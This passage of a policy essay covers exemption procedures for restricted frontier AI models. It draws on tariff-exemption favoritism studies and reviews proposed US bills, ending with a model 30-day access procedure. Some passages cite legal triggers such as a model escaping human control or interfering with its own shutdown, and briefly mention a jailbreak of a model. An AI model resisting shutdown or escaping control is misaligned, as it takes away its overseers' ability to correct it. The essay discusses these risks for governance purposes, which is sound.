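The cheapest improvement would be for an AI exemption office to number every serious inquiry, including phone calls and draft applications, and record whether the person applied, changed the request or gave up. The office should also keep both the first and final drafts. An auditor could then see whether officials had improved a weak application or talked a strong applicant out of applying.

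The office should also keep the evidence for and against each factual claim for as long as anyone might need to review the decision. The FBI required Woods files, which hold the supporting evidence for claims in surveillance applications, but had no clear rule on where or how long to store them. When it searched for the files behind more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 were missing or incomplete, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

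Officials could also write down their predictions. If they give each of 200 approved hospitals a 2% chance of misusing a model within a year, about four should do so. If 12 do, the officials were too optimistic, and if none do, they may have been too cautious. This works only if the office checks usage logs at all 200 hospitals, since otherwise it will count only the misuse that gets reported in the news.

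Two teams could also separately decide the same random sample of applications. If they disagree about 20 out of 100, at least one team must be wrong each time, so at least 20 of their 200 decisions (10%) are mistaken. The real figure could be higher because the teams may share some mistakes. To catch those, the office could slip in invented applications whose correct answer it already knows, some with a hidden link to a criminal group and some harmless but odd-looking.

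Wrongful refusals are harder to measure. The office could ask refused hospitals a year later what they did instead, and ask a random sample of eligible hospitals that never applied why they didn't. For less dangerous models, it could also give limited access to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise narrowly refuse. If 60 of them used the model for a year without misusing it, the true rate of misuse in that group would probably be below 5%.

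That experiment would be reckless for a model that could cause a disaster in the wrong hands. It also couldn't rule out rare misuse, because showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 applicants, none of whom misused the model.

There are too few frontier developers for statistics on restrictions to be of much use, so officials would have to learn from each case. Before restricting a model, they could record what they expect an attacker to do with it, how much harder the same attack would be with models already on sale, and what evidence would change their minds. Six months later, a reviewer from outside the office could compare those predictions with what had happened. For Fable 5, the reviewer could have started with Anthropic's tests of less capable models.

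## Favoritism and lobbying in the granting of exemptions

Some wrong decisions result from favoritism. An official may favor a company because it donated to the party in power or might offer the official a job later. Secrecy makes this hard to prove in security cases, so the best measurements come from trade. In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs on steel, aluminum and a wide range of Chinese goods, then let companies apply for exemptions, one product at a time. Officials decided more than 100,000 of these requests and published the results, so researchers could compare the companies that were approved with those that were denied.

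### Routes to capture

Private meetings are the simplest way for lobbyists to capture the officials who grant exemptions. A lobbyist can tell an official that nobody else makes a certain part, and a competitor that does make it never gets the chance to reply.

Officials may also ask a frontier developer to help write the test for exemptions, because it understands its own safeguards better than any regulator does. The test could then favor that developer's models. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that developers may lobby for safety standards or rules on computing power that would burden new competitors, and notes that the heads of Google and OpenAI had both asked for more regulation. But Google and Microsoft had also pressed the European Union to regulate companies that build products on AI models instead of the companies that make the models. A developer's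 call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it wants to shut out competitors.

Officials may be lenient toward a company that could later employ them, and former officials can ask old colleagues for favorable treatment. There is less evidence on this "revolving door" than its reputation suggests. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) notes that relatively few studies show measurable gains to companies from their connections with civil servants. Korean universities that employed former officials received more grants, but Brazilian medical companies that hired former officials offered the government lower prices.

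A company can also object to a competitor's request, which costs little and may delay the competitor for months. Officials can demand payment for an exemption or refuse one to a company that has criticized them. Neither requires a bribe, since the payment can go to the Treasury and the President can order the refusal.

### Campaign donations and the China tariffs

The Office of the US Trade Representative, part of the President's executive office, decided the requests for tariff exemptions on Chinese goods. Its criteria included whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, and whether the product was important to "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial program. The Paris School of Economics paper *Exclusions for Sale?* (2024) reports that the exemptions covered $53 billion of imports and cost the government $12.6 billion a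 year in revenue.

In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether political connections also affected the decisions. Out of 52,747 requests, they analyzed the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies with complete data. Officials approved 14.6% of these. The researchers measured each company's lobbying and its political action committee's donations in the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew about the tariffs. They estimated how the chance of approval varied with this spending, controlling for company size, industry, type of product and other factors.

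An increase of one standard deviation in donations to Republicans, who controlled the White House, was associated with a 3.9-percentage-point higher chance of approval. The same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a 3.4-point lower chance, and the same increase in lobbying was associated with a 2.2-point higher chance. For a company with $7.3 billion in assets, about typical for the sample, one standard deviation in Republican donations was only about $44,000. Approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million, so a 3.9-point increase in the chance of approval was worth about $2 million per request.

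Lobbying may influence officials for an innocent reason, because lobbyists can give them useful facts. But a donation to Democrats seems unlikely to make a company's case less convincing. Fotak and colleagues therefore conclude that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents.

Companies don't donate at random, so something else about Republican donors could explain their success. The results for donations held up when the researchers left out heavily Republican states, when they left out the industries that gave most to Republicans, and when they allowed for each company's number of employees. The result for lobbying was weaker, and lost statistical significance when they allowed for differences between states. The 7,015 requests also came from only about 360 companies, so a few unusual donors could have strongly influenced the estimates.

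One of the other results is hard to believe. The study estimates that being on a list of Made in China 2025 goods cut a product's chance of approval by 67 percentage points, and explains that officials almost never approved such products. But in its own summary figures, 62% of approved requests were for products on that list, compared with 35% of rejected ones. This inconsistency undermines the reassuring conclusion that one of the official criteria mattered most, though it doesn't overturn the findings on donations.

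Political spending added a net 94 approvals to the 928 that the researchers would otherwise have expected. The net figure understates the distortion because it subtracts requests lost to punishment from those won through favoritism. Companies also did better if they hired lobbyists who had worked for the Trump administration or later joined it. Donors to Trump's inauguration and companies whose leaders had worked in government had no such advantage.

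### Lobbying as information

*Section 301 and politics* (Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, 2024) found that approval in the same program was about 10% more likely in counties where the Republican vote share was 10 points higher. Officials may have been favoring their voters or protecting places that China had targeted for retaliation.

Lobbying reports that mention the China tariffs measure lobbying on the tariffs more precisely than total lobbying spending does. Companies that lobbied on the tariffs were roughly 10 to 16 percentage points more likely to win an exemption, but the advantage grew with company size and was close to zero for the smallest companies. Companies that owned Chinese subsidiaries were less likely to win one, whether or not they lobbied.

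Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, gives a more favorable account of lobbying. A company knows better than officials how badly a tariff will hurt it, and hiring a lobbyist is a costly way to show the harm is real. Officials approved 22% of requests from companies that lobbied, compared with 13% overall, but many companies that lobbied got nothing. In Yan's model, lobbying helped officials find the products for which relief would do the most good. The government also set a lower tariff (21% instead of 24%) because it expected a higher one to provoke more lobbying. Together, these effects cut the economic damage from the tariffs by about 18%.

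The model assumes that lobbying works by conveying information and that officials' political preferences are fixed, so it can't rule out favoritism. Lobbying could have improved some decisions while donations distorted others. An exemption office could get much of the benefit of lobbying without the lobbyists by asking every applicant for the same evidence of harm and helping small applicants provide it.

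Individual case files might have settled some of these questions, but the Trade Representative's office kept poor records. Public Citizen quotes a July 2021 GAO report that found inconsistent case files and incomplete documentation of how the office made decisions. It is also unclear whether another administration would have behaved differently. In a Cato Institute brief on their study, Fotak and colleagues said they were still obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions processed under President Biden.

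### Objections from steel and aluminum producers

The steel and aluminum tariffs rested on national security grounds, and the Commerce Department handled exemption requests through BIS, the same bureau that controls AI exports. It posted the requests online and let American producers object, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 of these requests and found no link between political spending and approval, which they credited to the greater openness and oversight. That explanation may be right, but officials approved about 89% of the requests in the sample, which left less room for favoritism. The study also measured only the applicants' political spending, so it would have missed any influence by producers who objected.

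Auditors described an appearance of improper influence without claiming to have proved it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) examined more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested companies over 13 months. There was no official record of what was discussed in any of them. Within days of hearing from an objector, BIS changed an internal criterion in a way that would probably lead it to reject more requests, and auditors found no sign that applicants had a chance to comment. BIS also reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request, although its rules didn't allow appeals. The auditors had no evidence that BIS reversed any of them.

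Objections had a strong association with the outcome, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), which covers decisions up to November 2019:

| | Denied after an objection | Denied without one | Share of objections from the five most active companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 82% | 14% | 49% |
| Aluminum | 47% | 7% | 87% |

An objection should matter when the main test is whether an American company can supply the product. But Commerce relied on what the companies wrote without checking it. Objectors had to certify that their claims were true and could be prosecuted if they lied, but that threat is little deterrent if nobody verifies the claims. Although the tariffs were supposed to protect national security, GAO found that Commerce hadn't decided any request on national security grounds.

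Commerce also missed its own time limits more often when a request drew an objection, in 96% of those decisions compared with 79% of all decisions. It had planned for 4,500 requests and received more than 100,000.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) examined 115 contested files, 100 of them picked at random, and found no documented reason for the decision about American supply in 58%. In 41%, officials had recommended denial even though the objector's information was missing or incomplete. Officials turned down one applicant because an American producer said it could supply the product, but the producer never answered when the applicant asked for prices. Another applicant said it had paid more than $40 million in tariffs on tinplate after officials denied its requests while the objector's product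 was still in trials.

The auditors couldn't say how many denials were wrong, and the department disputed some of their findings. But a producer that could block a competitor's supplier by filing an unverified form had an obvious reason to do so.

### Paying for permission to sell chips to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within US limits on exports to China. The H200 is much more powerful. Over nine months, the US government changed its position on exporting both.

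| Date | Decision | Payment to the government |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | BIS tells Nvidia that it needs a license to sell the H20 to China | None |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says officials have promised to grant licenses | None announced |
| August 2025 | Licenses for the H20 begin | 15% of revenue from the sales |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 | 25% |
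| January 2026 | BIS replaces its presumption of denial with case-by-case review | 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China |

Nvidia's competitor AMD agreed to the same 15% for a similar chip. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down.

The 15% deal faced two strong legal objections. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported goods because it depended on the cargo's value instead of the exporter's use of the port. A share of revenue has the same flaw because it also depends on the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a license application. Nvidia's agreement to pay would be a weak defense,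 since a company that can't sell without a license has little choice.

The January tariff avoids the most obvious form of both objections because it taxes imports, which the government may do. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States because BIS requires a laboratory there to test them before they go to China. A challenger could argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, since the chips enter the country only to be tested and sent on to China.

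It is hard to see who would bring that case. Nvidia wants its licenses, so it has little reason to sue, and competitors and members of the public would face limits on standing and on judicial review of export controls. An unlawful payment can therefore continue as long as Nvidia and the government accept it.

The sequence looks like successful lobbying by Huang but doesn't prove it. The administration was also negotiating with China over trade, and its officials argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Even if those were the real reasons, the payment is a problem. At 25%, the government collects $2.5 billion on $10 billion of sales, which gives it a financial reason to approve them. The payment also doesn't make the chips any less useful to China's military.

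US approval didn't guarantee sales. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20. In late February 2026, Nvidia said that it had earned no revenue from the small amounts of H200 products the US government had approved for Chinese customers, and that it didn't know whether China would allow the imports.

### Whether the frontier-model framework favors large developers

According to Stan, a coalition of more than 25 groups wants the White House to publish its framework. The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, because companies left out of the preview have to guess what the framework requires.

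There is good evidence of unequal access, but nobody has shown how much it harms smaller developers. A company that has seen the rules can run the right tests early and plan its launch around the review. But the framework covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, which few small developers can build, and the companies that officials held back in June were two of the largest. Secrecy probably does the most harm to a developer whose next model may come close to the threshold, especially if it plans to publish the weights, which it can't take back.

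The partner lists may give some companies a bigger advantage, because a security company with early access to a restricted model can find flaws in its customers' software before its competitors can. Since officials now reportedly approve the lists, they may be favoring some security companies over others as well as keeping the model away from criminals. There is no public evidence that officials have refused a partner for political or commercial reasons.

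The Center for American Progress raises two more alarming possibilities. Officials could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee, or they could hold back one developer's model while releasing a model from a competitor that the President's family had invested in. Conner presents both as hypotheticals. The tariff study and Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic make favoritism and punishment realistic concerns, but the D.C. Circuit saw no such retaliation in the related case. Neither the study nor the rulings concern the framework.

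Publishing the partner decisions would let researchers detect only gross bias. In the tariff study, researchers could detect an effect of about four points because they had thousands of requests. If 200 organizations applied for access to a model, half of them Republican donors, and officials approved about half of each group, chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap in approval rates. To find subtler favoritism, researchers would have to compare individual files.

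### Matching remedies to routes

A contact log addresses private meetings only if it records what people said. The Commerce inspector general could establish that meetings had taken place, but not whether officials had discussed pending cases. Within a day or two of each contact, an official should record which application came up and put any new factual claim in the file, where the other side can answer it. Classified details could go in a separate version for auditors. Some lobbying would then shift to other channels, so the log should also cover calls from legislators and the White House. According to press reports that Fotak and colleagues cite, members of Congress from both parties intervened in the China tariff process for particular companies.

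Recusal keeps an official with a conflict of interest out of a case, and is aimed at the revolving door. A criminal statute already bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. It doesn't apply to the President or Vice President, so it wouldn't prevent the investment scenario that Conner describes. An AI office should extend recusal to cases involving a former employer's direct competitors, since someone who used to work at OpenAI could help it by delaying an exemption for Anthropic. But few people understand frontier models well, and most of them have worked for a developer. If strict recusal left nobody able to judge the tests, the office could let a conflicted expert answer technical questions in writing while someone else made the decision.

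Requiring several agencies to decide together makes private lobbying harder, because a company has to persuade all of them. This works only if the agencies vote on the merits. According to Yan, representatives of 22 federal agencies took part in the China tariff process, but only to check whether customs officers could administer each exemption. Joint decisions also do little to stop a President who wants to reward a donor, since the agency heads all work for him. And if every agency has a veto, a company that wants to block a competitor's exemption needs to persuade only one of them. A majority vote with written dissents would reduce that problem.

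Published grants let outsiders look for patterns, as the tariff research shows, but they don't necessarily stop favoritism. The Trade Representative's office published its decisions, and share prices rose less after an approval when the company's donations had already made approval likely. Investors seem to have understood that donations improved a company's chances, but the system continued. Publication needs to lead to an investigation by someone with access to the files.

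Random audits can detect favoritism, but they are better at catching repeated favors than single ones. If an official grants five improper exemptions a year and auditors read a random 10% of files, they have a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the official grants only one large favor, the chance is 10%. Auditors should therefore read every file on the most valuable exemptions and sample the rest. Officials will learn to write files that look proper, so auditors should sometimes call the applicant and check the facts themselves.

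Favors are less valuable when an exemption is open to everyone who qualifies. An exemption from the China tariffs covered every importer of the same product, so a donor that won one also helped its competitors. A published exemption for hospitals would work the same way, and would help hospitals that can't afford a lobbyist. Large companies would then have more reason to influence its requirements. A rule that every hospital must employ ten full-time security specialists might sound prudent but exclude nearly every rural hospital, so officials should have to explain which danger each requirement addresses.

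An expiry date limits the damage from a bad exemption, but it also makes it easier for officials to punish critics by refusing to renew. The China tariff exemptions lasted a year, so officials had a new chance to do this at each renewal. Renewal should be automatic unless an official identifies a new risk or a breach of the conditions.

A public docket, where anyone can read a request and respond, exposes false claims by applicants but also lets rivals obstruct them. When a steel producer objected to a request by saying it could supply the product itself, Commerce could have required it to offer the product at a stated price, and ignored the objection if it refused. In an AI case, a competitor might report a jailbreak to delay a launch. Officials shouldn't dismiss the report because of that motive, since competitors are often well placed to find real flaws. They should reproduce the attack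 and then try it on comparable models, including the competitor's own.

Payment and punishment are the hardest forms of influence to prevent, because the pressure may come from the officials who are supposed to enforce the rules. Congress has already banned fees for export licenses, so another ban would add little unless someone could enforce it. An AI statute could give competitors the right to challenge a payment in court.

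To protect developers from being punished for criticizing officials, Congress could borrow a rule from employment cases. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), once a public employee shows that protected speech was a motivating factor in a dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. A developer could meet its burden by showing that soon after it criticized officials, they treated it worse than a similar company. Some developers would abuse the rule by criticizing officials just before an expected refusal, so timing alone shouldn't be enough.

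## Proposed AI review laws and a model procedure

Members of Congress, policy analysts and Anthropic have proposed rules for restricting AI models. Their proposals deal mostly with how the government could impose a restriction, and much less with how a user could get an exemption.

### The House bills

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft relied mainly on disclosure and audits. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk assessments and hire licensed auditors.

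In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill based on one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed procedure of the proposals. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

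The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would bear the burden of proof and have to show the developer all the information it relied on. The bill has no express exception for classified evidence, so officials might have to disclose it or drop an allegation. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time.

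Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have learned much more in June, because the order would have had to describe the danger, the criteria for lifting the restriction and any available fix. But the public might have learned no more than it did. The bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift a restriction. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to consider whether the law was constitutional. A restriction that lapsed after 45 days could therefore go unpublished and, apart from a constitutional challenge, never be reviewed by a court.

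The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a valuable protection, but officials could try to avoid it by claiming a different or less serious danger. Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence in his June 12 letter, and a future Secretary could use export controls again for the same stated reason.

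An order under the FRONTIER Act could cover particular people, uses or means of access, so the Secretary could write exemptions into it. But only the developer could apply to have the order lifted or narrowed. A hospital that needed the model would have to persuade the developer to apply on its behalf.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a different emergency power in a US House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to limit or shut down an AI system after finding that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, or a system's unintended conduct killing at least 10 people or doing at least $100 million in damage. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, since structured testing doesn't count.

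Lieu argues that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and describes a shutdown as the last resort. The bill is looser. It requires a "proportionate" response but doesn't make officials try a milder measure first, and it sets no end date. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and five days of silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

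### Anthropic's draft and the outside reforms

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, would make the government go to court before blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk. The draft uses the same numerical thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

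The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department and consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The draft would also let the independent evaluators who check models certify themselves, whereas the House bill requires them to have a license.

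Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody does. He promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces his statement and argues that officials should take down a dangerous model first and argue about it afterward.

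A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so delay is a smaller problem than weak evidence. Evidence about a newly discovered flaw may be too thin to satisfy a skeptical judge. Congress could let Commerce act alone for a few days, then require a court order to continue. Congress would also need to decide whether export controls remain available. The draft reportedly bars other agencies from suspending models, but Cimino said it wouldn't replace export controls, which Lutnick used in June.

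De Mooy and the Center for American Progress offer principles rather than draft laws. De Mooy would limit each review to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. If officials repeatedly failed to report on their work, their authority would expire unless Congress renewed it.

| Proposal | Who may restrict | Required showing | Duration | Exemptions | Publication | Appeal |
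|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Possible within an order; only the developer may apply | Final orders, renewals and rescissions | Commerce hearing, then federal court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident has occurred | No limit | Providers serving only personal, academic or non-commercial users | None required; report to Congress | Same Secretary, or D.C. Circuit |
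| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above set thresholds | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | A court decides from the start |
| De Mooy | Executive branch, under a named legal power | Published standards | Fixed maximum, then release by default | Published criteria for early access | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of restrictions | Another government authority |
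| Center for American Progress | Executive branch | Left to Congress | Temporary | Not addressed | Mandatory disclosure | Courts, possibly Congress |

### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to start again. Obernolte and Trahan's bill has sponsors from both parties, which should help if they reintroduce it.

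The Senate was further behind before the election. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bill, but bipartisan talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The new Democratic majority will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto a bill limiting his power over AI models, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

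Congress can investigate without the President's signature. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing to create an AI committee with subpoena power if they won, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Such a committee could demand the unpublished framework and the records behind the June letters.

### A 30-day procedure for access

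None of the bills would give users their own right to apply for an exemption. The procedure below would add that right. Its proposed day counts are in calendar days from filing and would apply to access to a restricted model that stays on its developer's servers.

| Step | Latest day | Existing practice it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 0 | CFIUS's five-page declaration |
| Completeness check | 3 | CFIUS's limit for accepting or commenting on a notice |
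| Agency views | 13 | Export licensing, where BIS may treat the Defense Department's silence as no objection |
| Draft refusal with an unclassified summary | 16 | BIS's notice that it intends to refuse; No Fly List letters |
| Reply | 23 | BIS's 20-day reply period, shortened |
| Decision, signed by a named official | 30 | CFIUS's certification of cleared deals |
| Publication | 7 days after the decision | OMB's published waiver summaries |
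| Appeal | 14 days to file, 21 to decide | Satellite-license appeals, which also cover missed deadlines |
| Expiry | 1 year after the decision | The one-year waivers in the 2024 national security framework |

Suppose a firm called Wardline, with 25 employees, defends the networks of 40 hospitals and wants to use a restricted model to find flaws before criminals do. On day 0, it files a short form naming its owners, the hospitals, the 12 employees who will use the model and the company that stores its logs. On day 2, officials ask who owns the log company, and Wardline answers the next day. Officials get only one round of questions about completeness. If they had said nothing by day 3, the application would have counted as complete.

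The office handling the application asks CISA, the NSA and the health department for their views. CISA and the health department support the application. On day 12 the NSA objects, citing a classified report.

On day 16, the office sends Wardline a draft refusal. According to the unclassified summary, someone used a Wardline administrator's account in September to connect to a server run by a ransomware group. Wardline finds in its records that its own investigator made the connection while tracing an attack on a client. On day 20, it sends the office the investigator's notes, the client's report and the name of an FBI agent who received a copy at the time.

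The NSA confirms that the times match and withdraws its objection. On day 27, a named official approves the request on three conditions: Wardline may test only its clients' networks, must keep the filter against self-spreading malware on, and may not test medical devices. A week later, the office publishes the conditions, the time taken and the fact that an agency had objected. It describes Wardline only as a hospital security firm, to avoid making it a target.

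Wardline starts work but, on day 37, appeals the ban on testing medical devices. On day 58, a security-cleared reviewer from outside the office rules that Wardline may test devices that aren't connected to patients. The exemption expires on day 392. If Wardline applies for renewal at least 30 days before then, it keeps its access until officials decide.

This result depended on good records and a specific summary. If the investigator had kept no notes, Wardline might have lost despite being innocent. To guard against a vague summary, the reviewer should be able to reject it, and Wardline should be able to ask for a lawyer with a security clearance.

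If officials miss the day 30 deadline, Wardline gets temporary access with full logging, unless an agency has made a specific written objection. In that case, a more senior official has five days to decide. An agency could abuse this exception by objecting to everything, so the office should publish how often each agency's objections still stand after a reply.

### A hospital under attack

In a hypothetical case, ransomware shuts down a county hospital's computers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The hospital has no exemption and can't wait 30 days for one, so it calls a duty officer, much as an exporter can use BIS's expedited process. The officer calls back on a number already in government records to check that the caller isn't an impostor. CISA has two hours to object, and by 6 a.m. the hospital gets seven days of access.

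Every step before the decision is reduced to a phone call or skipped. The ordinary review begins on Monday, and the hospital can pause it while its staff restore patient care. If the NSA then finds a serious problem, officials can suspend access, but someone may already have misused the model.

The attackers may also control the hospital's accounts, in which case giving the hospital access to the model could give them access too. The hospital should use the model only from clean computers outside its network, which a small hospital may not have at 2 a.m. A safer arrangement would let an approved firm such as Wardline take on an emergency client immediately and report having done so within 24 hours. Most of the work under the procedure would then take place before the attack, in approving enough firms to cover hospitals across the country.

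### A research group with no contacts

In a hypothetical case, six researchers at a Pittsburgh nonprofit study flaws in insulin pumps. Four are foreign nationals, and none of them knows anyone in government. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would need the developer to apply on their behalf, which it might not do for such a small customer. Under the model procedure, they file for free, with help from an adviser who plays no part in the decision.

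On day 13, an agency reports that it can't verify the backgrounds of two of the group's members. The draft refusal repeats this, and the group replies with university records and letters from colleagues. These show that the two are real researchers, but can't prove that no foreign government has pressured them. Requiring officials to give reasons helps applicants much less when the reason is that officials don't know enough.

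Suppose officials think there is a 3% chance that a research group is dangerous. They value the research at $50,000 and expect a dangerous group to do $5 million of harm. Under the cutoff formula for weighing wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals, they should refuse if the chance exceeds about 1%, so they should refuse this group. If the researchers work in an isolated laboratory that cuts the possible harm by 90%, the cutoff rises to about 9%, and officials should approve the group.

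On day 30, officials approve access at a laboratory 200 miles away. For six people with little money, that may amount to a refusal. The office could pay for travel or certify a nearby university laboratory, but it can't do this for every group. It should separately record approvals that applicants may be unable to use, and check later whether anyone used them. Otherwise, its approval rate would overstate how many applicants got access.

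### Speed, secrecy, cost and permanence

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Thirty days is a long time when developers release new models every few months. But the procedure delays one user's access, not the model's development, and an exemption could carry over to an updated model that passes the agreed tests. The model restriction needs a faster process because a mistake there affects every customer. Mark and Scher also recommend that a law define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to proceed. A similar rule for users would entitle anyone who meets the published conditions to access unless officials prove a specific danger.

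The draft refusal creates a more serious security problem. If Wardline were a front for criminals, they would learn from the summary that someone was watching their server. A criminal group could apply through several shell companies to find out which ones officials had identified. Identity checks and a limit on repeat applications would make this harder. Officials could also ask the independent reviewer for permission to withhold the summary, but some honest applicants would then be refused without knowing why.

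The cost looks manageable. If 1,000 organizations applied each year and each case took 25 hours of official time, the office would need about 14 full-time reviewers. If 50 applicants needed a cleared lawyer at $15,000 each, the total would be $750,000. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the staff that the consulted agencies would need. Applicants would also spend time on the form, so a trade association should be able to apply once for many small hospitals with the same security arrangements.

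The hardest objection to answer is that exemptions could make a temporary restriction permanent. Once the largest banks and hospitals have access, they have less reason to fight the restriction, and those still excluded have the least influence. The FRONTIER Act makes the Secretary justify each renewal, but a determined Secretary could issue about 20 renewals in five years.

The Center for American Progress suggests a possible congressional override, but an override would probably require a new law, which the President could veto. Congress could instead make every restriction end after a year unless a court finds that the danger remains. The government would have to show that the restriction still gives defenders useful protection, which will be difficult once anyone can download another model with the same abilities.
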